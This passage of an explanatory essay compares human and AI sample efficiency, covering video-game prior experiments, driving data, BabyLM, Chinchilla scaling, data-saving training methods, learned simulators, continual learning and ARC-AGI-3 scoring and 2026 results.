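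This is a strong reply to the idea that people learn well because of the volume of their sensory data, but a weaker one to the idea that some kinds of experience are especially useful. A deafblind child still handles things, moves around and finds out what happens, and this may teach far more per bit than watching. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. But he gives no count for signed language, which a child of fluent signers may see all day.

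### Educated adults and untrained networks

Many of the most dramatic comparisons are between an adult and a network that starts with random weights. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much the adult's prior knowledge helps.

In one experiment, forty people played a small game in which a robot climbs platforms and ladders to reach a princess. Without instructions, they finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. Another forty played the same game with its pictures replaced by uninformative textures, and took about two minutes and 6,500 actions. A reinforcement learning agent designed to explore out of curiosity needed about 4 million actions for either version. Replacing the pictures therefore reduced the human advantage, measured in actions, from about 1,300 times to about 600 times.

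The main experiment used a larger game in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door. Dubey and colleagues made versions that hid different visual cues but kept the same layout and shortest solution, and recruited 120 people for each version.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
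| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures that disguise the platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects with misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

Knowing specific facts, such as that keys open doors, helped players less than two general assumptions. One is that anything standing out from the background is worth investigating, and the other is that things that look alike behave alike. When all the visual cues were hidden, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

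The experiment shows that much of people's speed in a new game comes from what they already know. It doesn't show what a person with no prior knowledge could do, because even in the hardest version players still knew that things fall and that the left key moves them left. The 20 minutes also can't be compared with a machine result, because the larger game was too hard for the reinforcement learning agents of the time. At the pace of the first experiment, 20 minutes would be about 60,000 actions, far fewer than the agent needed for an easier game. The study also doesn't show whether the players' assumptions came from evolution or childhood, or how much experience it took to learn them.

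Agents have improved greatly since 2018. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that plans with a learned model of the game, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play per game.

Comparing an educated adult with a pretrained model is fairer, but Patel argues that the gap persists even then. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, whereas AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

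The amount of data companies pay for is a poor guide to the minimum a model needs, and other evidence suggests that models can sometimes learn from less. A pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar software tool after reading its documentation once. Je and Raffel's pretrained model needed from dozens to thousands of examples, so pretraining seems to close the gap with people for some new skills and leave a large one for others.

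### Learning to drive

Driving is the standard example of the gap between people and models, but the ratio depends heavily on which figures are compared. Newman assumes a teenager needs up to 100 hours of practice, while Patel assumes about 20. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, which is about 8 million hours at 25 miles an hour. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, or 400 million hours at the same speed. These totals are 400,000 and 20 million times Patel's 20 hours.

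By age 16, the teenager has also spent about 93,000 waking hours learning how objects and people move. If all those hours count as training, the ratios fall to about 90 for Waymo and 4,300 for Tesla. Patel says the difference is at least three to four orders of magnitude even with this experience included. Tesla's ratio is in that range, but Waymo's is below it when only road miles are counted. Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, and each billion adds about 430 to its ratio.

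Fleet mileage is also a poor measure of how much driving a car needs to learn from. It includes years of passenger trips made after the cars could already drive, and a company doesn't necessarily train on every mile. A robotaxi service also has to be much safer than a new teenage driver, and when errors fall as a power law with more data, the last improvements require most of the data.

The car is also at a disadvantage because its computer limits the size of its network, and larger networks generally need less data to reach the same level of performance. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is only a guess, the teenager's network is more than 4,000 times larger than any that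 fits in the car's memory.

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's practice with a fleet's data, and proposes a fairer test. A developer would give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by 30 hours of driving with little instruction. He says no known algorithm would become a human-level driver this way. He argues that if one could, somebody would already have used it, because this approach would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

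This is a better argument than the raw ratio because it holds life experience constant. But it relies on what companies have chosen to do, and they might have avoided such a method because the trained model would be too big for a car or too expensive to train. Byrnes rejects both explanations. The essayist he was answering thinks size is a major obstacle, and gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The larger model would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current car computer. Two years is far more than 30 hours, though much less than a teenager's life so far. The essayist also concedes that models still need some missing ideas before they could learn to drive the way people do.

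### Training models on a child's share of text

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits the amount of text models can train on and compares what they learn from it. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Since 2025 they have also had to limit repetition, so that a model reads at most 1 billion words in total, or 100 million in the smaller category. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that children don't go over the same input hundreds of times. About 28% of the text the organisers provide is speech from recorded conversations with children. The rest is mostly children's books, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and adult conversation. Entrants may use their own text instead.

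The 2025 results varied widely by skill. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on child-sized amounts of text did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, trained on trillions of tokens, on a grammar test in which the model chooses between two nearly identical sentences. On tasks about understanding text, the models trained on less text did worse than both Llama and people. Most scored only a few points above guessing on basic knowledge of the world. They also failed to develop reliable in-context learning, so the organisers had to give them extra training for the tasks about understanding text.

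Progress between competitions has been uneven. In 2025, the best competition entry in the 100-million-word category averaged 36.6 across the tests, below the 43.5 scored by a version of the previous year's winning design. In the 10-million-word category, the top entries scored 42.3, and the best of the older designs scored 37.4. Many teams ordered the text from easy to hard, as in a school curriculum, but changes to the model's design or training objective worked better.

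A model developed by an AI system led the 10-million-word category on 8 September 2026. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* describes how Qiushi Engine, an autonomous research system from Zhejiang University, read the literature, ran the experiments and developed the model. One of its methods was to restate passages in fewer words, which left room within the word limit for other material. An earlier participant also reported, in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, that recombining data can help make up for a small dataset.

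Qiushi Engine's model scored 42.25, and the best entry from another team scored 41.80. These totals aren't comparable with those from 2025 because the tests changed. The ten models in the comparison scored 67% to 73% on grammar and between 36 and 41 on everyday physical reasoning, where random guessing would score 37.5.

Frank suggested that children may also benefit from seeing what words refer to and from talking with other people. BabyLM results have so far given little support to either idea. In 2025, the only entry in the picture category did not beat the organisers' own models, though the image data they supplied may have held it back. No entry that learned from a teacher model beat the best text-only entries. Choshen and colleagues therefore ended both as separate categories.

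The most striking result for interaction comes from Mayer Martins and colleagues, whose small model wrote stories that a larger Llama model scored for readability, coherence and creativity. The small model first had ordinary training on 90 million words. Feedback on about 331,000 stories then raised its storytelling score above that of a model trained on 500 million words. They count the 1 million words of interaction as equivalent to 410 million words of text.

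That count covers only the words the student read, not the stories it wrote or the vast amount of text the teacher learned from. The teacher supplied both the training signal and the final score. Most other test results hardly changed, though the score for keeping track of objects in a story rose from 30.3% to 33.1% in the model with the most earlier training.

Wilcox et al. (2025), a review by BabyLM's organisers, concludes that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. Most of the trillions of tokens in the usual comparison therefore seem unnecessary for learning grammar, but nobody has yet shown that the amount of text a child receives is enough for learning about the world and reasoning flexibly.

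### What remains of the gap

The corrections don't simply multiply together, because they apply to different skills and use different units. Each leaves its own ratio:

| Comparison | How many times more data the machine uses |
|---|---|
| All words, with Frank's limits for people and 10–100 trillion tokens for models | 25,000 to 3.3 million |
| Words needed before in-context learning develops | 12 to 25 |
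| All sensory experience, converted to tokens | 100 to 10,000 |
| Sight by age 12, in raw bits | about 1/15 |
| Remaining senses of a deafblind child, in raw bits | at least 13 |
| Disguised video game, 2018 agent | about 600 |
| Driving, with earlier life included and simulation left out | 90 to 4,300 |
| Grammar tests, or early vocabulary from sound | roughly 1 |

After considering the objections, Patel still estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models. The lower end is easier to defend, since you only get a ratio in the millions by using the largest training sets and ignoring sensory experience. Frank also expects a gap to remain after fairer testing, because adults pass most of the tests given to language models despite having encountered far less language.

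Byrnes thinks the brain learns much more efficiently than any existing deep learning method in the ways that matter for human-level AI, though he gives no ratio. The essayist he was answering attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons, and expects developers to close much of the rest with known methods that use more computation per example.

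## Trading computation for data

A developer with little data but plenty of computing power can save data by training a larger model or doing more calculation on each example. But Patel thinks people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models, so the saving would have to be very large to close the gap.

### What a larger model saves

The best-known formula for how a model's size and training data affect its performance is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted to the results of more than 400 language models:

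L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting the next token of new text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training data, because text isn't perfectly predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data.

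Training takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer on a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The compute-optimal model is the one with the lowest loss for the budget. Starting from there, we can work out how much data an infinitely large model would save:

1. If the developer makes the model 1% larger and cuts the data by 1%, the size term falls by about a% and the data term rises by about b%. At the optimum these changes cancel out, so a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.
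2. The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they equal (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
3. An infinitely large model has no size term. If it reaches the same loss with D' tokens, then B/D'^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
4. Therefore D/D' = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

The original exponents were a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, which give an 8.5-fold saving. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the results from a published plot and got a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, which give a 7.1-fold saving.

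The model called Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens for each, or 1.4 trillion in all. With the corrected constants, larger models would reach the same loss with these amounts of data:

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1,400 billion | none |
| 700 billion | 390 billion | 3.6 times |
| 7 trillion | 255 billion | 5.5 times |
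| 70 trillion | 215 billion | 6.5 times |
| Infinite | 188 billion | 7.4 times |

The limit is 7.4 rather than 7.1 because Chinchilla is slightly smaller than the optimal size under the corrected law. The first tenfold increase in model size saves more data than all later ones combined.

### Whether people are on a different curve

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the limit at about ten times and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve from current models. He was replying to the idea that people need little data because their brains are large. The essayist whom Byrnes was answering makes a version of this case, arguing that because a lifetime limits how much data a brain can receive, evolution would have favored adding synapses, even though this would be a poor use of a fixed computing budget.

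The corrected law supports Patel here. A model with 150 trillion parameters, one for each synapse in the brain, would need about 208 billion tokens to match Chinchilla. That is roughly 1,000 times the 200 million words that Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood.

Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, which is true of the constants that researchers have found but not of all possible ones. If a and b were both 0.1, the saving would be 2^10, or 1,024 times. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted laws to two large sets of training runs, and the exponents give savings of about 3 to 14 times. Its preferred law raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power, but the formula for the saving is the same because equal sums still give equal losses.

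The starting point makes a bigger difference. Developers often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, mention ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, the corrected law gives a saving of about 175 times. This estimate is uncertain because Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla law is least accurate when size and data are badly out of balance. Still, some of the raw gap between people and models probably comes from developers' preference for small models.

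It's also unclear where people would appear on the curve. The law describes next-token prediction, and the essayist notes that in 2022 language models were already better at this than people. Someone who has encountered 200 million words doesn't match Chinchilla's loss, so the factor of 1,000 doesn't measure how much better people learn. A proper comparison would need a similar law for skills that people are good at.

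Patel is right that developers can't cut the data needed by a factor of thousands just by making compute-optimal models larger. But the constants describe training in which the model sees each text about once, and other methods could have a different curve.

### Reading the same text many times

The simplest way to spend more computation on limited text is to train on it repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that making up to four passes over the same text works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text, and that the benefit of further passes shrinks quickly after about 40. Too many passes cause overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training text but gets worse on new text.

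Kim and colleagues studied what a developer could achieve with 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. With standard settings, both extra passes over the data and extra parameters eventually made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. So without changing the training method, a developer can't get even the data saving that the Chinchilla law predicts for larger models.

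One change was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training and makes it harder for the model to memorise individual passages. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The other change was to average the predictions of an ensemble, a group of models trained separately from different random starting weights.

Kim and colleagues then calculated how much data the standard method would need to match each result:

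| Method | Saving measured | Saving with unlimited computation (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

The measured ensemble consisted of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal model for 200 million tokens has 10 million parameters, so the ensemble is 700 times that size. It was also trained on the text several times, so training it took thousands of times more compute. But the final model doesn't have to be large. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

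The experiments covered 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves for all three methods had almost the same exponent. If this holds at larger scales, the data savings would stay at about a factor of five rather than grow with scale.

Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold saving in data when they gave an existing model extra training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, and a single model trained on 73 billion averaged 39.2%. The comparison favors the ensemble because the single model used the original training settings. Updating the weights after smaller batches of text had raised the score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the larger training run might have gained from the same change.

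The measured data savings have since grown. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total that trained on 100 million tokens, about as many words as a child hears, and matched a standard model trained on a billion. This tenfold saving is relative to another artificial learner, not to a child.

Another approach trains the model to restore missing tokens instead of predicting the next one. Models trained this way are called diffusion language models. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that they overtake ordinary models when both train on limited data enough times. They argued that adding noise to an ordinary model's training helps but can't close the gap. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) disputes this and attributes most of the advantage to the random removal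 of tokens during training. It reports that ordinary models can do as well with suitable regularisation, meaning methods that discourage memorising.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also found that regularisation explains most of the difference between diffusion and standard models. They trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With ordinary weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the standard one 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered the diffusion model's loss to 3.48 and the standard model's to 3.42. Adding a training exercise that hid random tokens from the standard model lowered its loss a little more, about as much as 1.3 times the data would.

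Xu and colleagues found that the Chinchilla law fits this kind of training badly. The law implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size, but in their experiments large models gained more. The limit of seven or eight times therefore shouldn't be treated as a general limit on how much data computation can save.

Time may be a tighter limit. Training updates a model's weights after each batch of text. Extra processors can share the work within a batch, but each update has to wait for the previous one. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) found that training repeatedly on the same text works best with small batches, probably because the noisier updates discourage memorising. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a billion tokens of text, the best batch size was 64 sequences, whereas comparable models usually train with 512 to 2,048.

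With batches of 512, this model did best after 8 passes. Reducing the batch size to 64 increased the useful number of passes to 20. Joining the documents in new combinations on each pass, along with changing how the model represents tokens, increased it to 32. A smaller model could benefit from up to 240 passes.

Training with small batches requires many more updates in sequence. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens could need more than 20 years to get close to its best result. Developers can finish sooner by using larger batches, but the loss will be higher. So even with unlimited processors, they couldn't use these methods in full on today's largest training sets.

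### Making new training data

A developer can also use computation to produce more text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, tried to do this without taking knowledge from a stronger model:

1. They searched the training collection for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements its method.
2. They trained a language model to write one document of each pair when given the other.
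3. They gave this model documents from the collection, and it wrote a large number of new ones.
4. They trained the final model on the real and artificial documents together.

Ordinary training teaches a model how words within a document are related. Yang and colleagues wanted to add information about how documents are related. They report that the new documents were more than paraphrases, often presenting an idea from the original in a different way.

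The experiments trained models on up to a trillion tokens in total. In the largest, the method had only 50 billion tokens of distinct real text, and the comparison model was trained on the same text repeated 20 times. The new method did better. The essayist reports that it recovered up to about 60% of the question-answering improvement achieved by a model with 20 times as much real text. If scores rise with the logarithm of the data, that is like having about six times as much text. But the comparison matched computation only for the final training run. Finding the pairs, training the model that writes the documents and generating them all took additional computation.

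A stranger proposal is to start training on data that contains no language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated such data with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The grid was 12 by 12 cells, and each cell had one of ten values. A small neural network with random weights set each cell's next value from its current value and those of its neighbours.

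Each training sequence had a different rule, so memorising earlier sequences didn't help a model predict how the grid would change. It had to work out the rule from earlier steps in the same sequence. Lee and colleagues hoped this would teach the model a general skill that it could later use on language. They left out the simplest patterns, which they identified by how far each sequence could be compressed.

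The models trained on 164 million of these tokens before their ordinary training on text, code or mathematics. In most comparisons, this lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%, and by 8.6% for the best model with 400 million parameters. (Perplexity expresses the loss as roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to choose between.) The models also reached the ordinary model's final result 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Lee and colleagues found the automata more useful as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

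Later work has made this result look much weaker. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the experiments and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. When they initialized the token embeddings with smaller random values, the ordinary model improved by 9.0% and the advantage of the automata disappeared.

Stern and colleagues also compared methods with the same total computation. Even with 100 million tokens of text, rereading the text lowered the loss more than using part of the computation on automata or other artificial data. When they added extra computation for the automata instead of taking it from the text, this helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text but not with a billion. The models quickly lost their ability to predict the artificial data once they began training on language. Mixing the artificial data in throughout training prevented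 this but didn't reliably improve their language skills.

The essayist had cited the automata as an improvement that saves both data and computation, though he expected most future data savings to require more computation. The new results remove much of the support for that example but fit his expectation.

### Practising in a learned simulator

An agent that plays games or controls a robot can get more from limited experience by practising in a simulator that it has learned, often called a world model. Details vary, but a typical system works like this:

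1. The agent acts in the real environment and records what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
2. A neural network learns from these records to predict the next situation and reward after any given action. This network is the simulator.
3. The agent starts from a recorded situation and chooses an action. The simulator predicts the result, the agent chooses again, and this continues for several steps.
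4. The training program changes the agent's weights to favour actions that led to high predicted rewards.
5. The agent returns to the real environment, and the new records correct some of the simulator's mistakes.

An agent that takes 1,000 real actions and then 100,000 simulated ones gets most of its practice without new data. The simulated practice requires computation, however, and is useful only where the simulator's predictions are accurate.

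EfficientZero V2, the Atari-playing system from Wang and colleagues (2024), also plans with its simulator. Before each move, it samples possible actions and spends most of its computation on the promising ones. During training, it reanalyzes old records with its latest simulator, so it can learn more from the same experience later.

In its test on 26 Atari games, the two hours of play allowed per game came to 100,000 actions. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score, the average was 2.43 and the median was 1.29. Some very high scores raise the average, and the essayist lists examples at both extremes:

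| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | about 70,000 |

People beat every learning agent in the comparison on nine of the games, including these last three. The other six were Amidar, BattleZone, Freeway, Frostbite, Hero and Ms. Pac-Man. Most of the nine involve exploring large mazes or taking many correct actions before getting any reward. The agents do best at fast games with frequent rewards.

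A simulator is little help if the agent has never found the reward, because there is no record of what leads to it. People can use what they already know to guess what is worth trying, as Dubey and colleagues' game experiments showed. Developers can also reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agent57, an earlier agent, used this method to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a larger Atari collection, though without the two-hour limit.

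The Dreamer systems do most of their learning from simulated practice. DreamerV3 (2023) handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples, a task that takes thousands of decisions. Dreamer 4 (2025) collected diamonds without playing the real game during training. It learned a simulator from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside it. Earlier systems that learned by imitating recordings did substantially worse, despite using 100 times as much data.

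The simulator learned most of what it could about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours of recordings included the players' key presses and mouse movements. This could matter outside games, because ordinary video is plentiful but rarely comes with a record of the actions that produced it.

Dreamer 4 is good evidence that a simulator can replace trial and error in the real environment. It is weaker evidence of human-like sample efficiency, because the 2,500 hours of recordings it learned from equal about 156 days of play at 16 hours a day. The recordings also contain the results of human exploration, so the agent didn't have to discover that diamonds exist or where people look for them.

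Language models mostly learn new tasks from actual attempts. In programming there is little reason to use a simulator instead, because running the real program often takes less computation than predicting what it would do. Simulators would be more useful for work where each attempt is slow or expensive, but the essayist notes that nobody has demonstrated one that covers close to the range of things language models do. A commenter on his essay adds that people plan in large steps, such as going to the airport, while most learned simulators predict one small action at a time.

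Learned simulators have not closed the gap with people in driving, although Waymo and Tesla both train their software in them.

### Whether imagined experience counts as data

How sample-efficient these systems are depends on what counts as a sample. AlphaZero learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, without using any human games, so it learned from no examples if only data from outside the system counts. Byrnes prefers to count the 40 million games it played against itself. He would still consider that number important even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 games with a real opponent or simulator to learn the rules and had played the other 39,999,900 internally.

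AI systems can need far more experience than people to learn the same game. AlphaStar, which reached a high level at the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of human games and then about 13,300 years of playing against itself. A person can become competitive in less than a year. AlphaStar therefore needed at least 18 times as much experience as a person if we count only the human games, and at least 13,300 times as much if we include self-play.

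Byrnes argues that imagined experience takes the place of other experience, because someone who plays chess in their head or goes over a memory is paying little attention to the world. A person who played one game, real or imagined, every waking hour until the age of 18 would play about 105,000 games. AlphaZero played about 380 times as many. He would leave out the gains from rereading text for the same reason. He accepts that these methods are useful to a developer with plenty of computation and little data, but he doesn't think they make a machine's learning more like a person's.

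The main objection is that the brain may practice much more than people notice. A commenter asked Byrnes whether unconscious simulation could run far faster than real life, and he said he didn't find this plausible. Sleep is a harder case for his argument, because replaying the day's events at night doesn't use up waking time. Hasson's word-learning models needed this kind of nightly review, but that doesn't show how much replay a child's brain does, and without that number nobody can fairly count total practice.

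Counting only outside data, and measuring computation separately, is the right way to judge whether a shortage of data will hold developers back. Byrnes's count is more useful for judging whether the brain has a better way of learning. If a machine needs 40 million imagined games to reach a level a person reaches with 100,000, the person is still learning more from each game.

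## Learning during use and how it is measured

AlphaZero could play 40 million practice games before anyone relied on its chess. A model that starts an unfamiliar job gets no such practice, so its usefulness depends partly on how quickly it improves while it works. People use "learning on the job" to mean three different things: using what is in the context, keeping notes outside the context, and changing the model's weights. In the strict sense, continual learning means that a model makes lasting improvements through use without losing its earlier skills.

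### Context, notes and weights

Of these, learning from context takes effect fastest and is also lost soonest. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes and responds to an essay that Patel published in June 2025. Patel says that when he drafts an essay with a model, the first few paragraphs it suggests are bad, but its suggestions become good after he rewrites those paragraphs and shows it his versions. The model loses this improvement when the session ends.

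Each new token also takes more computation as a session gets longer, because the model has to take account of more text. When the context is full, the software drops the oldest material or replaces it with a summary. Patel complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

A model can write down what it has learned, and a search system can later put the relevant notes back into its context. The notes last as long as someone keeps the file. Storage is cheap, but the model has to reread the notes each time, and they take up space in its context. Notes fail when the model doesn't find the right one, when the note is wrong, or when the skill is hard to put into words. Patel compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving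 the next student written instructions, a method that would teach no one to play.

Zvi Mowshowitz replies that a model's notes can be much richer than a letter to the next student. They can include hundreds of thousands of tokens of worked examples and programs that do part of the job. The reason for an optimisation can go in a comment beside the code. The policy writer Dean Ball described a similar case in February 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 looked through his old projects without being asked, found a data problem he had run into two months earlier, and planned around it.

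A change to a model's weights lasts, takes up no space in the context window, and could hold skills that nobody can write down. The main problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the model learned before. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, by the news site Transformer. Developers can reduce it by mixing old material in with the new. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each set takes little storage, but LoRA suits small adjustments better than large new skills.

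Google has tried designs that keep learning after training. Titans, from December 2024, has a small memory network that changes its own weights when it gets surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, has some weights that change quickly and others slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but its largest version had only 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. Google also didn't test whether HOPE could pick up new skills in real settings.

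Another reason for developers to keep weights fixed is that if every conversation changed the model, users could teach it bad behaviour, and safety tests from before its release might no longer apply.

### What a learning curve for work would plot

The right evidence of learning during use would be a learning curve for a new kind of work, with experience counted in hours or attempts. People and models would start with the same materials, get the same feedback, and take tests at the same points. Another test in a new session would show how much of the improvement lasted.

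Suppose a new employee does 30% of a job acceptably in the first hour and 80% after 100 hours, while a model starts at 60% and never exceeds 65%. An ordinary benchmark would measure only the first hour and rank the model ahead. Patel made a similar complaint about models in 2025. He accepted that they might start out better than an average person at many tasks, but said they didn't improve with practice as an employee does.

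Few such curves exist, partly because human time is expensive. The evaluator METR assumes a rate of $150 an hour for a junior AI researcher. At that rate, following ten people for 100 hours would cost $150,000 in wages. METR notes that most benchmarks of AI research either have no human results or have a single score after 8 or 40 hours, which gives only one point on the curve.

It is also hard to find tasks that are new to a model, because it may have read about almost any job that people already do, and developers can train on similar tasks once a test becomes public. A curve also needs scores from partway through the work, which are hard to get unless unfinished work is easy to check. A later METR note on measuring agents points out that someone who expects to work for a week will start differently from someone who expects to work for a day, so both people and models should know their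 budget in advance.

*EdgeBench*, ByteDance's study of long tasks, recorded how models improved over 12 hours or more. The best-known comparison with people uses much shorter tasks.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation had said in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that it hoped the games' scoring would allow the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency.

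Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

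The score depends on the number of actions. For each level, the foundation takes a human baseline from people who completed it on their first try, using roughly the middle performer (the third best of five, for example). A model's score on the level is:

(human actions / model's actions)^2

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 would score 1%. But the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the median human number of actions. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A model that completes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions, then gets stuck, scores 25% × 6/15, or 10%, so a very low score doesn't mean that a model made no progress.

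*ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100% of the games, in the sense that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. The foundation excluded games that didn't meet this threshold. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

An action is a move in the game. Reasoning between moves doesn't count, however long it takes. The score therefore measures how much experience a player needs, but not how much computation the player does with it.

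### From under 1% to 100%

The foundation's main results come from 55 games that it doesn't publish. Scores on them rose very quickly in 2026:

| Model | Month | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | see below |
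| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Two of Zvi Mowshowitz's posts, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, give the November scores for the standard setup. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% but doesn't name the setup, which was presumably an adapted one.

The setups differ in what a model can remember from one move to the next. In the standard setup, it keeps its visible replies but loses its private reasoning after every action, and when the record of the game gets too long, the oldest part is deleted. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move, without the reasoning behind its earlier plans. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and had old material summarized instead of deleted, its score on the public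 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one setup without company-specific settings so that comparisons are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September it was publishing results from both this standard setup and an adapted one. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapted setup made a bigger difference than the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning at its lowest setting, compared with 62.7% in the standard setup with reasoning at its highest.

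The adapted setup contains no hints about the games and only preserves the model's own work, so The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in giving the credit to the software around the model. The adapted setup is better for comparing models with people, because people also remember their reasoning between moves. The standard setup is more useful for comparing models with each other and for testing whether a model writes down the right information.

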